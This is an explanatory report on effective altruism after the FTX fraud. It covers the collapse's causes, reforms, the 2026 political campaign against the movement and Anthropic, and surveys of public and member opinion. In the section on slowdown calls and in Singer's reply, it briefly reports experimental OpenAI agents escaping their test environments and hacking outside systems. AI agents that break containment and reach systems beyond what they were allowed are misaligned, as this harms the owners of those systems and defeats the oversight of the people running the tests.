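MacAskill prefers an explanation of the fraud that doesn't depend on moral philosophy. It comes from the business professor Eugene Soltes, who interviewed well-known white-collar criminals for his book *Why They Do It*. Soltes found that they rarely weighed costs and benefits carefully. Their victims were distant, the harm came later, and early success brought praise instead of punishment that might have taught them caution. In one case, a former head of the consultancy McKinsey called a friend 23 seconds after a call with a company's board ended and passed on secrets from it.

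FTX also had almost nothing to restrain its managers. According to MacAskill, it had no functioning board, risk department or chief financial officer. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy, said he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". Colleagues had been asking for basic controls since 2018, so their absence was Bankman-Fried's choice. The lack of controls explains how he could take the money, but his appetite for risk and his philosophy are still relevant to why he wanted a company without them.

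The cryptocurrency boom explains much of the collapse's scale and timing. It turned a badly run trading firm into a $40 billion business in about four years, and the downturn of 2022 halved Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune and made money scarce. The industry had already embarrassed the movement once, when prosecutors charged Ben Delo, another donor to the Centre for Effective Altruism, over weak safeguards against money laundering at his exchange, BitMEX.

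Some people who knew Bankman-Fried blame his personality. Spencer Greenberg, who hosts Clearer Thinking, suspects that Bankman-Fried feels little guilt or emotional empathy, and cites Bankman-Fried's private remark that "my empathy is fake, my feelings are fake". MacAskill thinks this possible but notes that depression, autism or medication might also explain emotional flatness. He puts more weight on arrogance that grew with each successful gamble.

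One forum member argued that effective altruists must be unusually prone to fraud, because they had committed over 10% of the largest financial frauds in history while making up about a millionth of the world's population. That statistic is based on a single case, and any group that appears once on a list of ten or fewer frauds will account for at least 10% of the list.

The explanations are more compatible than their defenders sometimes admit. Fraud of this kind happens without any philosophy, and is to be expected in a bubble with no controls. Bankman-Fried's theory probably made extreme risks feel like a duty and gave him no firm reason not to take them with other people's money. The evidence doesn't show that the theory gave him the idea of committing fraud, or that he would have run an honest exchange if he hadn't believed it.

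### What the movement had said about honesty

Effective altruists had not recommended any of this in print. Greaves and MacAskill's argument for strong longtermism excludes acts that a serious moral rule forbids. In his reflections, MacAskill quotes his own view that someone unsure which moral theory is right should care a great deal about consequences but also accept side constraints. In *What We Owe the Future*, published three months before the collapse, he warned about people who do bad things while believing they are doing good. Soon after the bankruptcy, he wrote that the movement had for years stressed honesty and common-sense moral limits, and that Bankman-Fried "must have thought he was above such considerations".

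Those rules make it hard to call the fraud an application of effective altruism. But MacAskill has since admitted that he should have made the limits part of how he presented the ideas, instead of waiting to correct people who confused effective altruism with crude utilitarianism. Meanwhile, the movement's best-known organisations were holding up Bankman-Fried, a self-declared utilitarian who stated no such limits, as a model. 80,000 Hours had to add a notice to its interview with him saying that it no longer endorsed him as a positive example.

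MacAskill had also publicly praised Bankman-Fried for driving a Corolla, though he had visited the luxury complex in the Bahamas where FTX's staff lived. Torres calls such statements intentional lies. MacAskill says he believed them, partly because ten people shared the $30 million penthouse and Bankman-Fried's share was a tiny part of a $20 billion fortune. Either way, MacAskill was publicly promoting Bankman-Fried's modesty when he should have been scrutinizing his business.

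### Replies and reforms

The Future Fund's staff resigned within days. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues apologised to the people and projects that had been counting on the fund's grants. On 12 November, MacAskill wrote in *A personal statement on FTX* (2022) that he thought it more likely than not that FTX's managers had used customers' deposits to rescue Alameda.

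He then said little in public about it until the spring of 2024. His lawyers advised silence. By his account, he had a draft ready in March 2023, and Mintz came close to saying it would resign if he published it, because his words might influence other witnesses. Forum members disagreed about whether his silence had been wise. One, with 20 years in a multinational company, wanted the movement to present itself as another of Bankman-Fried's victims and avoid public soul-searching. Another replied that outsiders wouldn't believe the movement was a victim without evidence, and noted that an ordinary charity has to satisfy many independent donors after a scandal, while Effective Ventures had one donor that really mattered, Open Philanthropy, which was practically an insider.

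The reforms were mostly organisational. According to *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry*, Effective Ventures strengthened its finance and legal teams, tightened its policies and kept to its plan to decentralise. MacAskill said he would stay off boards for a while. He regretted having been a trustee, an adviser to the Future Fund and the movement's best-known advocate at once, because after the collapse each role stopped him from doing the others properly.

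Better written policies might not have been enough. After Delo's indictment, and before Bankman-Fried's millions arrived, the Centre for Effective Altruism announced a policy of checking its donors, with an outside firm to research anyone who gave more than $20,000 a year.

MacAskill also urged effective altruists to stop assuming that people who share their aims are unusually honest. He wrote that if everyone drives at 35 miles an hour in a 30 zone, they should now drive at 30. A commenter replied that the problem had been one man driving at 60 while his friends watched, so effective altruists should learn to confront each other. The events at Alameda support the commenter. Some effective altruists did confront Bankman-Fried in 2018, but he kept his company and, for another year, his seat on the Centre's board.

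### Why the affair returned in 2026

On 11 September 2026 Manifund, a platform that directs donations to charitable projects, announced that it had hired Caroline Ellison. *Caroline Ellison has joined Manifund* (Chen and Carol, 2026) disclosed that she had started a trial in July and a full-time job in August. For about two months she had published and helped Manifund's users under the name "Carol" without telling them who she was.

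Austin Chen, who hired Ellison, wrote that he believed in redemption. She had admitted her guilt, worked to repay creditors and served her prison term. He praised a tool she had built that found errors in Manifund's records. He also felt indebted to the Future Fund, which had paid for both the retreat that brought him into the movement and the conference where he met his wife. Ellison apologised again for her part in the fraud and said she understood why some people wouldn't want to work with her.

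Cate Hall, one of the first to comment, called the decision "truly terrible judgment" and expected it to damage other effective altruist organisations. Another reader found most of Chen's reasons personal and asked whether he had advertised the job or considered anyone else. Jacob Davis had a similar complaint about the movement as a whole. Jacobin put a photograph of Ellison leaving court at the top of his November article and wrote in the caption that the hiring had met "considerable uproar".

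The timing was bad, because Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name that same month and Torres published the essay on Anthropic's share sale a week after the announcement. But the hiring also gave people a new reason to object, unrelated to utilitarianism or the far future. Chen could defend hiring someone who had served a sentence for fraud, since she needs a job somewhere, but it is much harder to defend hiding her identity from users of a platform that handles other people's donations. Chen himself apologised for what he called a "minor deception".

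## The political campaign against effective altruism in the United States

In the autumn of 2023, a year after FTX collapsed, effective altruists gained a political reputation that had little to do with cryptocurrency. Politico reported in October that they were funding AI advisers across Washington. In November, OpenAI's board, two of whose members had close links to the movement, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman.

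### Policy fellows and the OpenAI board

Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first fellows of Horizon, a nonprofit that places technology specialists in government. By October 2023, current and former fellows were working at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees most involved in writing AI rules.

Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), a hostile commentary on the Politico story, singles out the think tank RAND. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity, and let its chief executive, Jason Matheny, decide how to spend both grants. Matheny had overseen technology and national security policy for the Biden administration. That September he also joined the trust that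 Anthropic had set up to choose some of its directors.

"Infiltrates" is too strong a word, because outside groups have paid for scientists to work in Congress since the 1970s and Open Philanthropy published the amounts of its grants. But a donor with firm views about AI law was paying people who advised the committees that write it, and Matheny had ties to both the donor and a company that such laws would regulate. Few people would accept an oil company paying for energy advisers in the same way. In *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, a reporter describes "a small army of adherents" in the capital and mentions observers who call the movement a cult obsessed with an AI doomsday.

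On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors who voted to remove him had ties to effective altruist organizations. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and joined the board in 2021, the year Holden Karnofsky gave up the seat that came with Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. Tasha McCauley had been a trustee of Effective Ventures. The other two, Adam D'Angelo of Quora and OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had no comparable ties. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days Altman was back and Toner and McCauley had agreed to step down.

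Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed Altman's firing on the directors' "religion" of effective altruism. Later evidence points to distrust of Altman. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the decision for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the old board had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said that year that Altman had concealed his ownership of OpenAI's start-up fund, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Directors with no ties to effective altruism might have fired him for the same reasons. But investors had watched a few people with links to the movement nearly empty a company worth tens of billions of dollars over a weekend, and they had a financial reason to fear a repeat, whatever the directors' motives.

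### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In 2024, some investors attacked California's SB 1047, an AI safety bill, by linking it to effective altruism. David Sacks, a host of the "All-In" podcast, brought this line of attack to the White House when he became Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025. That spring, while Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, he complained of an "AI Existential Risk Industrial Complex". The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1.

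Sacks returned to the theme in November 2025, when the administration was again looking for a way to override state laws. Roytburg (2025) reports in Fortune that Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" with backers such as Sam Bankman-Fried and Dustin Moskovitz. He cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium and traces much of their money to a small number of effective altruist donors.

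Weiss-Blatt's research supports the claim that a few people fund much of the advocacy. Sacks's argument also requires that the advocacy created the distrust of AI. People also dislike AI because they fear for their jobs or their privacy, and a list of grants can't show how much of their distrust comes from those fears and how much from think tanks. Bankman-Fried had in any case given nothing since 2022.

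The same month, the conservative Washington Examiner published investigations of a nonprofit that had placed fellows in government offices and of a fellowship for journalists. Donors close to the movement funded both the nonprofit and the journalism fellowship. So two years after Politico's report, the story of the fellows in government had become part of a Republican argument against AI regulation.

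Anyone making that argument had to explain why some Republicans wanted regulation too. By May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, had signed a letter from Humans First asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* quotes an analysis whose author accuses the movement of hiring half a dozen Republican lobbyists and firms "to provide them cover". That may have been the purpose, but most lobbies hire from both parties, and Bannon had little to gain from providing cover for Democrats. The theory is also impossible to refute if Democratic support counts as proof of partisanship and Republican support counts as proof of concealment.

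### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, promised in a speech at SpaceX that his department's AI "will not be woke". *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to ‘woke AI’ startup Anthropic* (Angelo, 2026) reports that by late February he had given Anthropic until that Friday to accept the military's terms or lose $200 million in work. The two sides had been negotiating for months. Anthropic supported every lawful use of its model Claude for national security except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026), but Hegseth wanted no exceptions.

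On Thursday 26 February, Dario Amodei said that he could not in good conscience agree, though he hoped to keep working with the military. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon's top research official, Emil Michael, then called Amodei "a liar" with "a God-complex". Trump ordered the whole government to stop using Anthropic's products and blamed "Leftwing nut jobs" for putting troops in danger, as Breaking Defense reported. After the deadline passed on Friday, Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, which would bar military contractors from doing business with it. The Washington Times (2026) notes that the government is believed to have previously used this designation only against foreign companies.

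In his announcement of 27 February about a contract, Hegseth accused Anthropic of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military, and mocked its "defective altruism". The forum post *Department of War* reproduces his text. The phrase "defective altruism" predates the later campaign, though it can look like part of it because Forlini quotes it alongside officials' remarks from September.

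Neither of Anthropic's exceptions depends on effective altruism. A civil libertarian could oppose mass surveillance without having heard of the movement, and a general could doubt that today's models are reliable enough to choose targets alone. Hegseth's underlying complaint was that a contractor had tried to tell the armed forces what they could lawfully do. That is a serious argument about who should control military technology, and it would have been just as strong whatever Anthropic's founders believed.

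Two days later, Sacks added his own charge, replying to an old video of the investor Marc Andreessen by pointing out that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic. His post drew nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative media group.

Courts have reached different conclusions about the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk and a parallel designation made under a different law. In August a federal court in California found that the parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation, accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reported in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

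### The slowdown calls and the "hoax"

In the summer, AI companies themselves gave the public new reasons for alarm. On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental OpenAI agents had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Wang (2026) recounts the response in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced an amended version of his FRONTIER Act. On 28 July 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research.

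In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that he had warned of human extinction and accused Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Amodei, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower development.

In Ireland on Sunday 13 September, Trump called people who wanted to slow AI a negative force. The next day he posted a series of messages on Truth Social. *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears* (Stan, 2026) quotes him asking when the leaders of an industry had ever demanded regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He compared the fear that AI might destroy humanity to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments. He also said Xi Jinping had just announced that China would not stand in AI's way, but did not say where Xi had announced it. Vice President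 Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, adds that Trump accused Democrats of stoking the panic and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day, Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, during an onstage interview at a conference run by Sacks's podcast. Over speakerphone, he promised thousands of executives and investors that "the robots will not be taking over". In the passages Basu and Stan quote, Trump attacks Amodei, Democrats and the idea of a slowdown, but does not mention effective altruism.

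His officials named effective altruism directly. That week the Department of War, as the administration calls the Defense Department, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and promised that the country would remain "AI DOMINANT". Michael told Fox News, as Scribner reports, that the push for AI safety came from a deep-rooted and "pretty dystopian" ideology. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) treats the post as part of a wider effort by the administration to cast effective altruists as the enemy.

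Sacks's explanation differed from Trump's. He and his co-hosts had already suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and growing competition from open-source AI. Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation. If Anthropic did, it arranged public criticism of itself, since Coxon was an employee who called the company irresponsible.

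Trump's and Sacks's explanations are hard to reconcile. Trump found the executives' request suspicious because regulation might bankrupt them, whereas Sacks thought the big companies stood to gain from the panic. Both could be right about different laws, since a mild licensing rule might protect large companies from small rivals, while a harsh one might ruin every company. Neither man considered in these remarks that the executives might simply be frightened of what they were building.

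### The "shrimp over families" memo

A memo attacking the movement began circulating inside the White House in the week of 21 September. Axios, which obtained the memo, reports that it was written by a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*). An AFP story carried by eNCA nevertheless calls it "a White House memo", and that description has spread. Given who wrote it, the memo is good evidence of what Trump's allies wanted White House staff to think, but it isn't a statement of government policy that officials have to defend.

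The adviser accuses effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living", and possible machine minds over Americans. The adviser calls Amodei, Amodei's sister and her husband, Karnofsky, "the Anthropic knot". The memo also mentions Bankman-Fried, and it brings up veganism, abortion and civil rights for digital minds without connecting any of those three directly to Amodei.

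The memo's list of grievances is well informed for a piece of propaganda. Effective altruists do argue that distance, species, date of birth and perhaps being made of silicon are poor reasons to discount someone's suffering. But the memo is wrong to use the word "over". A donor who buys bednets for Malawi instead of funding a scholarship in Ohio needn't care more about Malawians, because the same money may save a life in Malawi and help with a year's fees in Ohio. Shrimp get attention because people kill them in enormous numbers and improving their treatment is cheap, so even someone who gives each shrimp very little weight could find the work worth funding. Many voters would still dislike equal concern for foreigners if a defender explained it accurately, and to that extent the memo describes a real conflict of values.

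Its author chose the examples for Trump, however. Curi and Caputo write that the adviser drafted it with him in mind, and their sources say that Trump's surrogates see Amodei as an easy foil because of his politics and his work on safety. Months earlier, Anthropic's staff had asked whether Amodei could meet Trump, but the president's aides discouraged it, and one senior official told Axios that Amodei was "a little too weird" for the president. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company was also hostile, telling Axios that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

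### The Stanford Review's coordination charge

Wang's article appeared on 29 October in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper that Peter Thiel co-founded in 1987. He alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown, using the OpenAI incident, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. His evidence is mostly careers and donations.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015 and spoke at one of the movement's conferences in 2016. From 2024 to 2025 he was a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. He also advises a forecasting institute funded mostly by Coefficient Giving. Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, donated in April to a political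 action committee funded largely by Anthropic through another group. Wang links Encode to the movement through the donors it lists on its website.

This shows that people with long-standing ties to effective altruism helped run the letter. Readers could have guessed as much, since its organisers named both nonprofits. Some of the other links are weak. The Future Fund's staff resigned in November 2022, so its money reached Longview well before Hedley worked there. Wang ties Adler to the movement through a job at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose founder, Jason Crawford, is best known for arguing that the world needs more technological progress. Adler used to work on safety at OpenAI, which is a simpler explanation for his interest.

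The donations to the congressmen deserve more attention, because Anthropic is the second-largest contributor to Lieu's campaign committee and the largest to Obernolte's. A company that wants regulation may well expect something from the legislators who draft it. But Lieu has a degree in computer science and Obernolte has a master's in artificial intelligence, so any AI company would court them. Obernolte's speed in July is unremarkable because he was amending an existing bill.

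To show premeditation, Wang would need to produce a plan written before the events it exploited. OpenAI's agents escaped without help from Guidelight, and OpenAI disclosed the escape. Activists who have waited years for a vivid example will use one when it arrives, as opponents of nuclear power did after Chernobyl. Wang bases his argument on acquaintance and shared funding, much as Gebru and Torres do from the left, and in both cases this evidence doesn't show who made the decisions.

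### Values, policy or hidden influence?

The table sorts the main attacks by the charge the speaker put first. Some statements contain two charges.

| Date | Speaker | Statement | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2025 | Sacks | A $1 billion network manufactures distrust of AI | Covert influence |
| 27 February 2026 | Hegseth | Anthropic uses the movement's rhetoric to strong-arm the military | Policy |
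| 27 February | Trump | "Leftwing nut jobs" are endangering troops | Policy |
| 1 March | Sacks | Biden's AI staff went to Anthropic | Covert influence |
| May | Analysis in the Washington Examiner | The movement hires Republicans as cover | Covert influence |
| Early September | Sacks and co-hosts | The AI panic is a "psyop" | Covert influence |
| 14 September | Trump | The danger is a hoax, and slowing down would waste the lead over China | Covert influence, policy |
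| Mid-September | Department of War | "Americanism, not effective altruism"; AI dominance | Values, policy |
| Mid-September | Michael | AI safety comes from a dystopian ideology | Values |
| 16 September | Sacks | Somebody orchestrated Coxon's resignation | Covert influence |
| Late September | Trump's political adviser | Foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families | Values |
| October | Wang | Effective altruists planned the slowdown campaign | Covert influence |

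Covert influence is the most common charge, appearing in seven of the twelve statements, compared with four about policy and three about values. Sacks made four of the seven. Without him, the three kinds are about equally frequent, so conspiracy talk predominates partly because of one very active critic and partly because of the campaign as a whole. Journalists also chose which remarks to quote, and they probably favoured the colourful ones.

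The order of events suggests that threatened policies and business interests provoked the campaign, and that the movement's values gave the campaigners material for their attacks. Sacks attacked the network when the administration was trying to override state AI laws, Hegseth brought up effective altruism when a contractor refused his terms, and the September campaign began within days of the executives' calls for a slowdown. The fullest attack on the movement's values came last, from an adviser looking for material that would appeal to the president. Effective altruists had been writing about shrimp, foreigners and digital minds for years, and Republican officials had shown little interest. Forlini reaches a similar view, and describes the culture-war language as a way to discredit worry about AI before it leads to legislation.

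Interests explain the choice of target less well. Altman, Hassabis and Musk also asked for a slowdown, yet Trump's allies presented Amodei as its main advocate. He had already quarrelled with the Pentagon, his staff included former Biden officials, and people in the White House found him odd. His links to effective altruism made it easier for critics to sum up all of this in one phrase. Some officials may also sincerely find the philosophy repellent, as Michael seems to. But Curi and Caputo note that others in the administration had set aside their complaints before, which suggests their objection was negotiable.

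If the United States slows down and China doesn't, China may gain a military advantage. This concern deserves a separate answer, because people can hold it without disliking the movement's philosophers. It is a reason to race, but also a reason to seek an international agreement or keep advanced chips out of China. Many people in AI safety work on those chip controls, according to Olvera, but Huang, whose company sells the chips, has publicly criticised the controls.

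### How the movement answered

Abi Olvera, a former American diplomat, answered on 8 October that the public was judging the movement by its "loudest minority". She listed things effective altruists had helped bring about, including bans on pesticides often used in suicides in poor farming countries, the removal of lead from paint and turmeric, and a late-stage trial of a malaria vaccine. She said AI safety is becoming a separate movement, and that many people join it because they worry about AI and have no interest in effective altruism. Most of those she knows work on narrow problems such as cybersecurity or logging AI failures, and many would rather avoid the label "AI safety".

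Her description usefully corrects Sacks, who treats hundreds of groups as a single coordinated operation. But she also writes that some people who publicly put the chance of extinction above 50% privately think it is lower, and convey certainty to spur action. She bases this on conversations, and it may be unfair to people like Yudkowsky who plainly mean what they say. If she is right about even a few people, Sacks is partly right that the alarm is manufactured, though to a much smaller extent than he claims.

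In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026) answers the movement's critics by comparing its record with the Trump administration's. He writes that donors following GiveWell's advice have given $1.4 billion to charities, which should save more than 340,000 lives at about $4,100 each, while the administration's cuts to foreign aid have probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths. He points out that effective altruists warned a decade ago that AI systems might not follow people's wishes, and that OpenAI's agents have since hacked Hugging Face and an Australian government health database. He cites polls to argue that the public is closer to the movement than to Trump. He says he is not a doomer and thinks AI can go well.

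The lives saved are a strong reply to anyone who calls the movement a cult, but they don't answer the charge of hidden influence, on which Singer half agrees with his opponents. He writes proudly that effective altruists inspired the heads of AI companies to call for a slower pace. Sacks and Wang allege something close to this, but Singer thinks the influence was good and that nobody hid it. He also doesn't address the hard part of the shrimp accusation. He has argued for half a century that animals' suffering counts, and he could have explained why that doesn't mean neglecting one's family. Instead he ends with Republican tax cuts and advice about the midterm elections, which will not have persuaded anyone who already thought the movement was a branch of the Democratic Party.

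Zachary Robinson was conciliatory in an AFP report of 9 November. By then the New York Post had called effective altruism a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had called it "The AI Doomsday Cartel". Robinson saw the attention as a chance to open up, because "people are curious to learn about us now", and insisted that it was false to equate the movement with AI safety. He said the movement was recovering after several hard years, and cited attendance at its New York conference in October. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it healthy that the movement has no leader, but admitted that its story sometimes goes untold as a result.

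Robinson's approach assumes that critics have misunderstood. Some people who laugh about the movement's concern for shrimp have, and patient explanation might win them over. It will do little to persuade Sacks, who understands that many effective altruists want AI companies regulated and opposes them for it. It will not help with the left either. Gyauch-Lewis and Davis, writing in Jacobin, kept attacking the movement's money and its closeness to Silicon Valley through October and November, and they had no wish to protect the industry from regulation.

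## What surveys show about the public and the movement's members

Until at least 2025, very few Americans knew what effective altruism was, but Robinson and Sacks both assume that the movement matters to public opinion. Robinson hopes to win people over by explaining it better, and Sacks blames its donors for frightening the country about AI.

### How many Americans know the term

In a 2023 survey of 1,000 Americans by the polling company YouGov, 22% said they were familiar with effective altruism. Of those who had heard of it, 81% approved. If those figures were right, tens of millions of Americans approved of the movement a year after FTX collapsed.

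Polls that simply ask people whether they have heard of effective altruism almost certainly overstate how many have. "Effective" and "altruism" are ordinary words, so people can believe they have met the phrase when they haven't, and some say yes to avoid looking ignorant. *How many people have heard of effective altruism?* gives a better estimate. It reports an April 2022 survey of 6,130 Americans by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that also surveys the movement's own members. In that survey, 19% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but only 2.6% passed the strictest check of whether they had.

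In its later series of national surveys, called Pulse, respondents tick the terms they have heard of in a list. Anyone who ticks "effective altruism" and claims at least a basic understanding of it must then write a short explanation. To pass the strict check, the explanation must clearly refer to a core idea, such as doing as much good as possible through charity or a career, or to someone associated with the movement. Mentioning a scandal also counts. A vaguer allusion passes only the loose check, and a definition copied from the internet doesn't count.

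*Pulse 2024* reports the first wave, in which Rethink Priorities surveyed 4,890 adults. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 adults for a second wave in early 2025, and weighted their answers to match the adult population by age, sex, income, education, party and several other traits.

| Survey | Claimed to know the term | Passed a loose check | Passed a strict check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
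| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | about 1% |
| July–September 2024 | 12% | 2% | under 1% |
| February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | about 1% |

FTX collapsed between the first survey and the second, so the scandal doesn't seem to have made the movement famous. The apparent decline since 2022 may only reflect differences in how the researchers checked the answers.

The 2025 list also included a made-up term, "Globally neutral advocacy", which 8% of adults said they had heard of. Only 5% said they had heard of longtermism. Just 1–2% recognised each of William MacAskill and Nick Bostrom, about the same as for an invented person, while 62% recognised OpenAI, 20% Sam Bankman-Fried and 16% FTX. Even if everyone who really knew of effective altruism had also heard of Bankman-Fried, roughly nine in ten of those who recognised his name would not have known of the movement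 he gave to.

Low awareness limits the direct damage the scandals and the critics can have done. If 2% of adults know what effective altruism is, and all of them turn against AI safety because of it, national support for AI safety falls by two points. The critics' books and essays, which mostly attack longtermism by name, will have reached even fewer people.

But 2% of American adults is about five million people. Awareness was highest between the ages of 25 and 45 and rose with income and education. Men were two to three times as likely as women to know the term. Among people who had attended university, those who went to one of about 25 elite universities were more likely to know it. AI companies, think tanks and congressional offices recruit heavily from this part of the population, so hostility there could matter a great deal without showing up in a national average.

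### What people think once they know

Among the people in the 2025 survey who passed either check, 65–70% felt at least slightly positive about effective altruism and 20–28% felt negative. Very few people passed, so these percentages are imprecise. For scale, 1% of the 5,600 respondents would be 56 people, and the margin of error for a group that size is at least 12 points either way. In 2024, 51% of those who passed the strict check were positive and 38% were negative. Rethink Priorities tested the change between the two years and found that it could easily be due to chance.

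The clearest result is that people who had heard of FTX rated effective altruism lower. Among people who passed the strict check, those who had heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, against 5.6 from those who hadn't. The gap was almost as large among people who passed the loose check, and most of those with a negative view had heard of FTX. This may not mean that news of the fraud would turn other admirers against the movement. According to a reply in the comments under the report, some critics may have heard of the movement only through stories about the fraud. People who follow financial news may also differ from other people in ways that affect their view of a charity movement.

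At the end of the survey, everyone who hadn't heard of effective altruism read a short description of it. They read that effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of doing good, for example by comparing charities, and that their main causes are global poverty, factory farming and risks to the long-term future, such as AI. Of these respondents, 57% then rated the idea positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. Democrats liked it more than Republicans did, but Republicans were still 50% positive and 10% negative.

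This is some evidence against the theory that the values themselves provoke hostility. Hardly anyone objected to helping foreigners, farm animals or future people when a pollster described the idea politely. But sympathisers wrote the description, and they left out the claims that critics quote, such as that a dollar might do more for shrimp than for an American family, that digital minds might deserve moral weight, or that future people could outweigh everyone alive because there may be so many of them. A respondent can approve of comparing charities and still be appalled by Bostrom's calculations about future people.

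Approval of the description had fallen slightly since 2024, mostly because people moved from positive to neutral. The drop was largest among Republicans, older people and those with less education. Republicans had already been the least enthusiastic group in 2024. The drop came more than a year before the Trump administration attacked the movement by name, so those attacks can't have caused it.

### Students and FTX

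Students were a more worrying audience for the movement, which has recruited at universities from the start. Between November 2022 and February 2023, interviewers asked students on several campuses what they thought effective altruism meant, and where and when they had first heard of it. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* reports that 233 of them had encountered it.

Of the 233 students who had encountered effective altruism, 13 (5.6%) mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. The post first gave the figure as 18 (7.7%), and both counts are in circulation. The higher count mistakenly included five students who had mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried but had not encountered effective altruism. One of the people behind the post found the mistake after a reader commented that 7.7% seemed high.

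The corrected post says the 13 students were 1.1% of all respondents, but that percentage comes from the old count of 18. If 18 students were 1.1% of the sample, the sample had about 1,600 people, and 13 would be 0.8%.

Either count supports the post's main point that most students didn't associate effective altruism with the fraud. But the interviewers asked where students had heard of the movement, not what they disliked about it. A student who joined the mailing list in 2021 and was disgusted by FTX in 2022 would answer "at a freshers' fair" and not mention FTX. Another reader suggested asking people whether they had any concerns about effective altruism, which would have been a better question. The interviews also ended months before Bankman-Fried's trial put him back in the news.

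In May 2023 the Centre for Effective Altruism asked the organisers of student groups how worried they were about their reputation on campus. Their average answer was 3.8 out of 10. Only two mentioned FTX, and both said they had seen no effect, though one thought that might change in the autumn. Organisers can't easily tell how many students stayed away, because they see only those who turn up.

### Members after the collapse

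FTX did much more harm to opinion inside the movement. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities and the Centre for Effective Altruism asked 1,312 members about the crisis. Respondents rated their satisfaction with the community out of ten, then recalled how satisfied they had been at the start of November. The average fell by about half a point. Among the 951 members with ratings for both periods, 43% had become less satisfied, 53% hadn't changed and 4% had become more satisfied. Half a point is a bigger drop than it sounds, because people who would rate their own movement three out of ten have usually left it. One reader familiar with such surveys had never seen an average much below seven.

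Members blamed the people in charge more than the ideas:

| After the FTX crisis, share of members who | |
| --- | --- |
| had concerns about the movement's central organisations | 58% |
| had concerns about the community and its norms | 55% |
| had concerns about the leaders of those organisations | 48% |
| were less likely to associate themselves publicly with effective altruism | 38% |
| had lost substantial trust in public figures or leaders, leaving aside staff of FTX and Alameda | 31% |
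| had concerns about the principles or philosophy | 25% |

Two-thirds said the crisis had given them no concerns about the philosophy, and 25% said it had. That 25% is probably too low for everyone who belonged in October, because people who had concluded that utilitarian reasoning leads to fraud may have left by December.

Members' answers about the scandal also varied with the causes they prioritised, even though the scandal wasn't about longtermism. Members who gave more priority to the far future reported fewer concerns on every question and trusted the central organisations more. Those who cared more about global poverty and mental health had more concerns and were keener on reform.

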